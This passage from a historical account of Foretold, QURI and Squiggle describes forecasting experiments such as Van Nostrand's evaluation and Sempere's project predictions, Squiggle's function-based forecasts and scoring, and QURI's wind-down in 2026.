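A more serious problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources before reaching her verdicts. She estimated that this saved her up to an hour on some questions, but it also meant that a forecaster who posted evidence for one side could move the answer towards their own forecast. The bonus depended on beating the combined forecast, so sharing evidence should have been a bad strategy, yet several people wrote detailed comments. The organisers thought this may have been because the forecasters knew Van Nostrand would read them. They proposed a further test on questions with known answers, in which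 the evaluator would not see the comments.

Even without the comments, Van Nostrand and the network-adjacent group might have agreed because they shared biases. A reader suggested that people close to effective altruism may reject conventional wisdom on the same topics, which would make the group's forecasts look more accurate than they were and the crowdworkers' look less accurate. The organisers did not claim that the method had brought anyone much closer to the truth.

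The organisers checked whether Van Nostrand was consistent. She spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the other six and submitted new verdicts. The organisers found her highly consistent. But in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), her account of the main round, she called the draw unlucky because the two claims were narrow and factual, with little left to read. Several others, which she had stopped researching after an hour while still very uncertain, would have been a harder test. Rereading her notes tested whether she would turn the same beliefs into the same numbers, but a second researcher might have reached different beliefs.

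The organisers also worried that the most important questions might be the hardest to delegate to a crowd. In their example, a crowd predicting a venture capitalist's decisions might always answer "no investment", be right 99 times out of 100, and miss the one company that earns nearly all the money. In the experiment they found no correlation between a claim's importance and its difficulty, but all the claims were the kind a generalist could look up.

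### Later versions of the idea

The closest later tests used a different design. Participants in Ought's *Competition*, held in July 2020, predicted how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, would revise his forecast of when most researchers working on human-level AI would agree with certain safety concerns. They also tried to influence the revision by posting comments, which made feedback between forecasters and evaluator, a side effect in 2019, part of the task. Shah spent about 30 minutes on the original forecast and planned to spend two to five hours on the revision.

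Shah changed the forecast only a little. The probability that most of these researchers already agreed rose from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that they would agree only after 2100 or never rose from 35% to 40%. Ethan Perez won the prize for accuracy with a curve similar in shape to Shah's original. Someone who copied that original would have been fairly close, whereas in 2019 the priors were poor predictions and the forecasters could improve on them. The competition also did not test random checking, because it had only one question and Shah was certain to answer it.

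In Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), 23 people predicted one person's informed estimate of the computing power used in the largest AI training run before 2030. The question resolved as ambiguous, so it produced no evidence about their accuracy.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has since applied the idea using markets instead of averaged forecasts. Traders bet on how experts would rate the value of open-source software projects, and the experts rate only some of the projects. The foundation divides $350,000 among about 3,800 projects according to the market prices.

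## From Foretold to Squiggle, and the closure

Van Nostrand's experiment was one of five public communities that Gooen recommended to forecasters when he announced Foretold. Another covered the results of the 2019 and 2020 surveys of effective altruists and offered several cash prizes in each of two rounds. The other three covered Apple's products and share price, the blogger Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019, and posts on LessWrong, including how many votes Gooen's announcement would get.

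Gooen gave no question counts or results for the survey tournament or for the Future of Humanity Institute's internal forecasts. None of the five public communities was about AI, though the institute may have included AI questions in its internal forecasts, since AI was one of its research topics.

### Forecasts during the pandemic

By March 2020, Foretold had one community for predicting active coronavirus infections and another for general questions about COVID-19. The next month, it provided forecasting infrastructure for Epidemic Forecasting, a group that studied the pandemic, according to *Forecasting Newsletter* (Sempere, 2020). Sempere had done paid work for Foretold and disclosed the conflict of interest.

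Epidemic Forecasting had a team with good records on other forecasting sites. They made forecasts for countries and regions that needed them, and advised a vaccine company on where to hold trials with up to 100,000 participants. QURI helped the group with operations, forecasting and funding. In May, Sempere also added a tool that let the team draw a distribution by hand and send it to Foretold, so at least some of their work involved the platform. Sempere didn't say whether the vaccine forecasts did, or how accurate the team was.

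### Predicting which projects are worth doing

Sempere's own experiment in 2020 left a much fuller record. It applied Gooen's idea of predicting an evaluation to choosing what to work on. *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, Sempere's account of the experiment, describes a list of 20 possible projects. Ten forecasters used Foretold to predict how many upvotes each project would receive on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. Sempere planned to carry out the two with the highest forecasts, two chosen at random and two of his own choice. He did eight and published five.

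| Published project | Median forecast | 50% interval | Upvotes after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thoughts on Shapley values, a method of dividing credit | 51 | 33–74 | 31 |
| How long past technological projects took | 46 | 28–68 | 49 |
| Review of two books on survey design | 35 | 19–59 | 27 |
| Accountability in international supply chains | 34 | 15–57 | 22 |
| The influence of literature | 30 | 17–60 | 20 |

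Four of the five projects got fewer upvotes than the median forecast, but all five results fell inside the 95% intervals and four fell inside the 50% intervals. The forecasts also put the projects in the right order, except for swapping the top two. A random ordering would do at least that well on average once in 24 tries. However, the project on past technologies led to two posts, and Sempere counted the one with 49 upvotes, not the one with 20. With 20, the project would have tied for last place, and the forecast ordering would look much less impressive.

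Part of the optimism came from Sempere's bots. He used Foretold's bot feature to forecast from five perspectives, and averaged these to make a starting forecast. One bot copied the upvotes on his earlier posts, which was misleading because those posts covered topics he thought especially valuable. Another spread its probability evenly from 1 to 100. Bots made 111 of the 246 predictions, so individual people could do little to correct the aggregate. The most accurate forecaster, human or bot, was the Bent Cynic, a bot Sempere associated with being depressed.

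Forecasters in the 2019 experiment had a financial reason to withhold evidence, and Sempere's payment rule weakened it. He based half of each person's reward on how much they improved on the bots' forecast, and the other half on how much everyone else improved on it. About $100 of the $259 he paid out went to useful comments.

One participant made high predictions for the projects they wanted Sempere to carry out. This is a risk whenever forecasts influence a decision, and small prizes may not outweigh a strong preference about the result. Upvotes were also a weak measure of value, explaining only about 27% of the variation in Sempere's own ratings of 25 forum posts. He concluded that next time he would probably ask forecasters to predict scores from several judges.

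### One function instead of ten questions

QURI began in 2019 as an organization for Gooen's projects and those of Parallel Forecast, the team of Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros. It became a tax-exempt US nonprofit in 2020, and Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute that year to work on it full time.

By November 2020, Gooen was turning the text editor that Guesstimate and Foretold shared into a programming language called Squiggle. In QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)*, he hoped people would one day use it to submit complex predictions on Foretold and other platforms. Typing "5 to 10" still produced a lognormal distribution, and users could now also name distributions, combine them and write functions that return them.

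Squiggle could also multiply the heights of two curves at every point, which has the same effect as updating one forecast with independent evidence. If one forecast of a parcel's delivery time has a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 4, and an independent forecast has a mean of 14 days and a standard deviation of 3, the combined forecast has a mean of 12.6 days and a standard deviation of 2.4.

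Functions became Squiggle's main feature. Suppose a courier delivers 100 million parcels this year, and someone wants a forecast for each of the next ten years. On Foretold, this would take ten questions and ten distributions from every forecaster. In Squiggle, a forecaster could write one line, with t as the number of years from now:

`parcels(t) = (100 * 0.98^t) to (100 * 1.08^t)`

This gives a 90% chance that average growth will be between −2% and 8% a year. The 90% interval is 98 to 108 million parcels after one year, 90 to 147 million after five and 82 to 216 million after ten. A forecaster who changes their mind about growth edits one line instead of ten distributions, and a reader can get an estimate for year 15 without waiting for someone to write a new question.

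The saving is greater when there are more inputs. Gooen's example was a function that predicts the market value of any company at any time until 2050. Asking about 500 companies once a year for 30 years would take 15,000 separate questions. People can also build on each other's functions. Someone could multiply the parcel forecast by a forecast of the average postage to predict the courier's revenue. Squiggle would treat the two forecasts as independent unless the user specified a relationship between them.

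A single formula can also repeat one mistake in every forecast it produces. If the courier grows by 10% every year, all ten results will fall outside the 90% intervals. The function will seem to have failed ten times, though the forecaster made only one bad judgement about growth. Anyone comparing forecasters would need to remember that the ten scores are not independent.

Gooen called Squiggle a research project and warned that it had many bugs. He was its only active developer and estimated that ambitious versions could take from 50 to more than 5,000 engineer-years.

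### How to score a function

Gooen returned to the idea in 2024 with a proposal for forecasting tournaments. *Scorable Functions* starts with a question about whether an event will happen during the year. If the event hasn't happened yet, its probability should usually fall as the year runs out. A forecaster could write a bot that lowers the forecast from 90% in January to 10% in December, but the site would have to store a new forecast every day, and readers couldn't see what the bot would predict next month. Gooen suggested submitting the function itself, so that the site could run it for any date and show the forecasts for the whole year at once.

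In a tournament, the organisers would specify a function's inputs and outputs. In one of Gooen's examples, the function takes a month from January 2024 to December 2026, the central bank's interest rate and the unemployment rate, and returns a distribution of US inflation for that month. Forecasters would submit code and revise it whenever they liked. The site would keep every version, run each one with the actual interest and unemployment rates, and score the results by a rule the organisers had chosen in advance.

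A tournament like this can test only a small part of each function. After three years, it would have 36 monthly combinations of interest rates and unemployment to score. A function that gives absurd answers at 10% unemployment could still win if unemployment never gets that high, even though a policymaker might want to know about that case.

Squiggle already has a log score function for the scoring step, and its inputs closely match those of Foretold's scoring library. The function takes an estimate, an answer and an optional prior. The answer can be a number or a distribution, as on Foretold, and the prior has a similar role to the aggregate that Sempere used as the "market prediction".

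One of Squiggle's built-in examples compares a normally distributed estimate, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, against a normally distributed answer, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy is about 0.32 for the estimate and about 0.66 for the example's prior, which has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Squiggle measures loss, so lower numbers are better, the reverse of Foretold's convention. The estimate is therefore better than the prior by 0.34.

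Squiggle also inherited the problem of infinite penalties for gaps in a distribution. According to its documentation, such gaps can appear by accident because the software sometimes rounds very small probabilities to zero. Squiggle's scoring functions can compare forecasts, but they do not replace the rest of Foretold's prediction registry.

### Who would write the functions?

Gooen acknowledged that writing a function is harder than submitting one distribution, but thought people with some programming experience could manage it. A reader posting as dschwarz, head of the forecasting company FutureSearch and former chief technology officer of Metaculus, replied that it is hard even for skilled programmers. Most forecasters rely on intuition about the particular case, which is hard to turn into a formula.

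The reader's example was life expectancy in any country and year. A forecaster might expect the trend of the last 20 years to continue until around 2030, when a cure for cancer would add three years in rich countries and, two years later, a year and a half in poor ones. The reader asked whether that sentence didn't describe the forecaster's view better than a complicated function.

QURI replied that a site can't easily score the sentence, because it gives no uncertainty about the trend or the jumps, or even a probability that anyone will find the cure. A forecaster could also leave out the jumps and use a simple trend with a suitably wide distribution, which QURI expected to provide about 90% of the benefit. Someone who writes 100 forecasts in three times the time they'd usually spend on one shouldn't expect each to be as good as a forecast written alone. QURI also gave a version of the question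 to its AI tool for writing Squiggle, which produced a reasonable function with almost no editing.

The reply makes a good case that simple functions can be useful, and that AI can do much of the programming. The forecaster still has the harder job of deciding how likely a cure is, how large its effect would be and how uncertain to be about both. But forecasters who submit separate distributions for each country and year have to make the same judgements, even if they never write them down.

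Progress in AI later weakened Gooen's enthusiasm. In a comment on the proposal, he wrote that he had become "much less enamored" with it over the past year. He now expected people to ask a language model for a forecast when they needed one, so measuring how well the whole model forecasts would matter more than scoring individual functions. He still thought models might sometimes give their forecasts as functions.

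### When Foretold stopped working

The public record of work on Foretold becomes sparser after spring 2020. Gooen's last notebooks with Foretold in the title date from 16 April 2020, and two of the three he has published since are about Squiggle. *Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, March 2021) presented a search tool for forecasts from more than ten platforms. The tool included selected Foretold communities, so the site was probably still working then. In the 2024 proposal, Gooen imagined forecasters submitting functions on Metaculus and gave Squiggle Hub, QURI's website for Squiggle models, as an early example of the idea, but didn't suggest Foretold for either purpose.

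On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. He wrote that Foretold and Metaforecast had not worked for some time and that QURI would now formally end them. He gave no date for when Foretold stopped working, but it was probably between March 2021 and June 2026. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub would stay online, and QURI had enough funding for at least four years of basic maintenance.

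QURI was winding down in 2026 because Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt constrained by QURI's computing budget, had become more concerned that powerful AI might arrive soon, and expected to do more good there. He gave no reason why Foretold had already stopped working. A shortage of staff may have contributed, because QURI always had a small team and Gooen had been dividing his time between Squiggle, writing and administration since 2020.

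The announcement gave no date for completing the closure, and Gooen invited anyone who wanted to revive one of the projects to contact him. A programmer could set up a new copy of the site from Foretold's open-source code, but it would lack the old questions and forecasts, which Foretold kept in a separate database. Gooen did not say whether QURI would preserve, publish or delete them.
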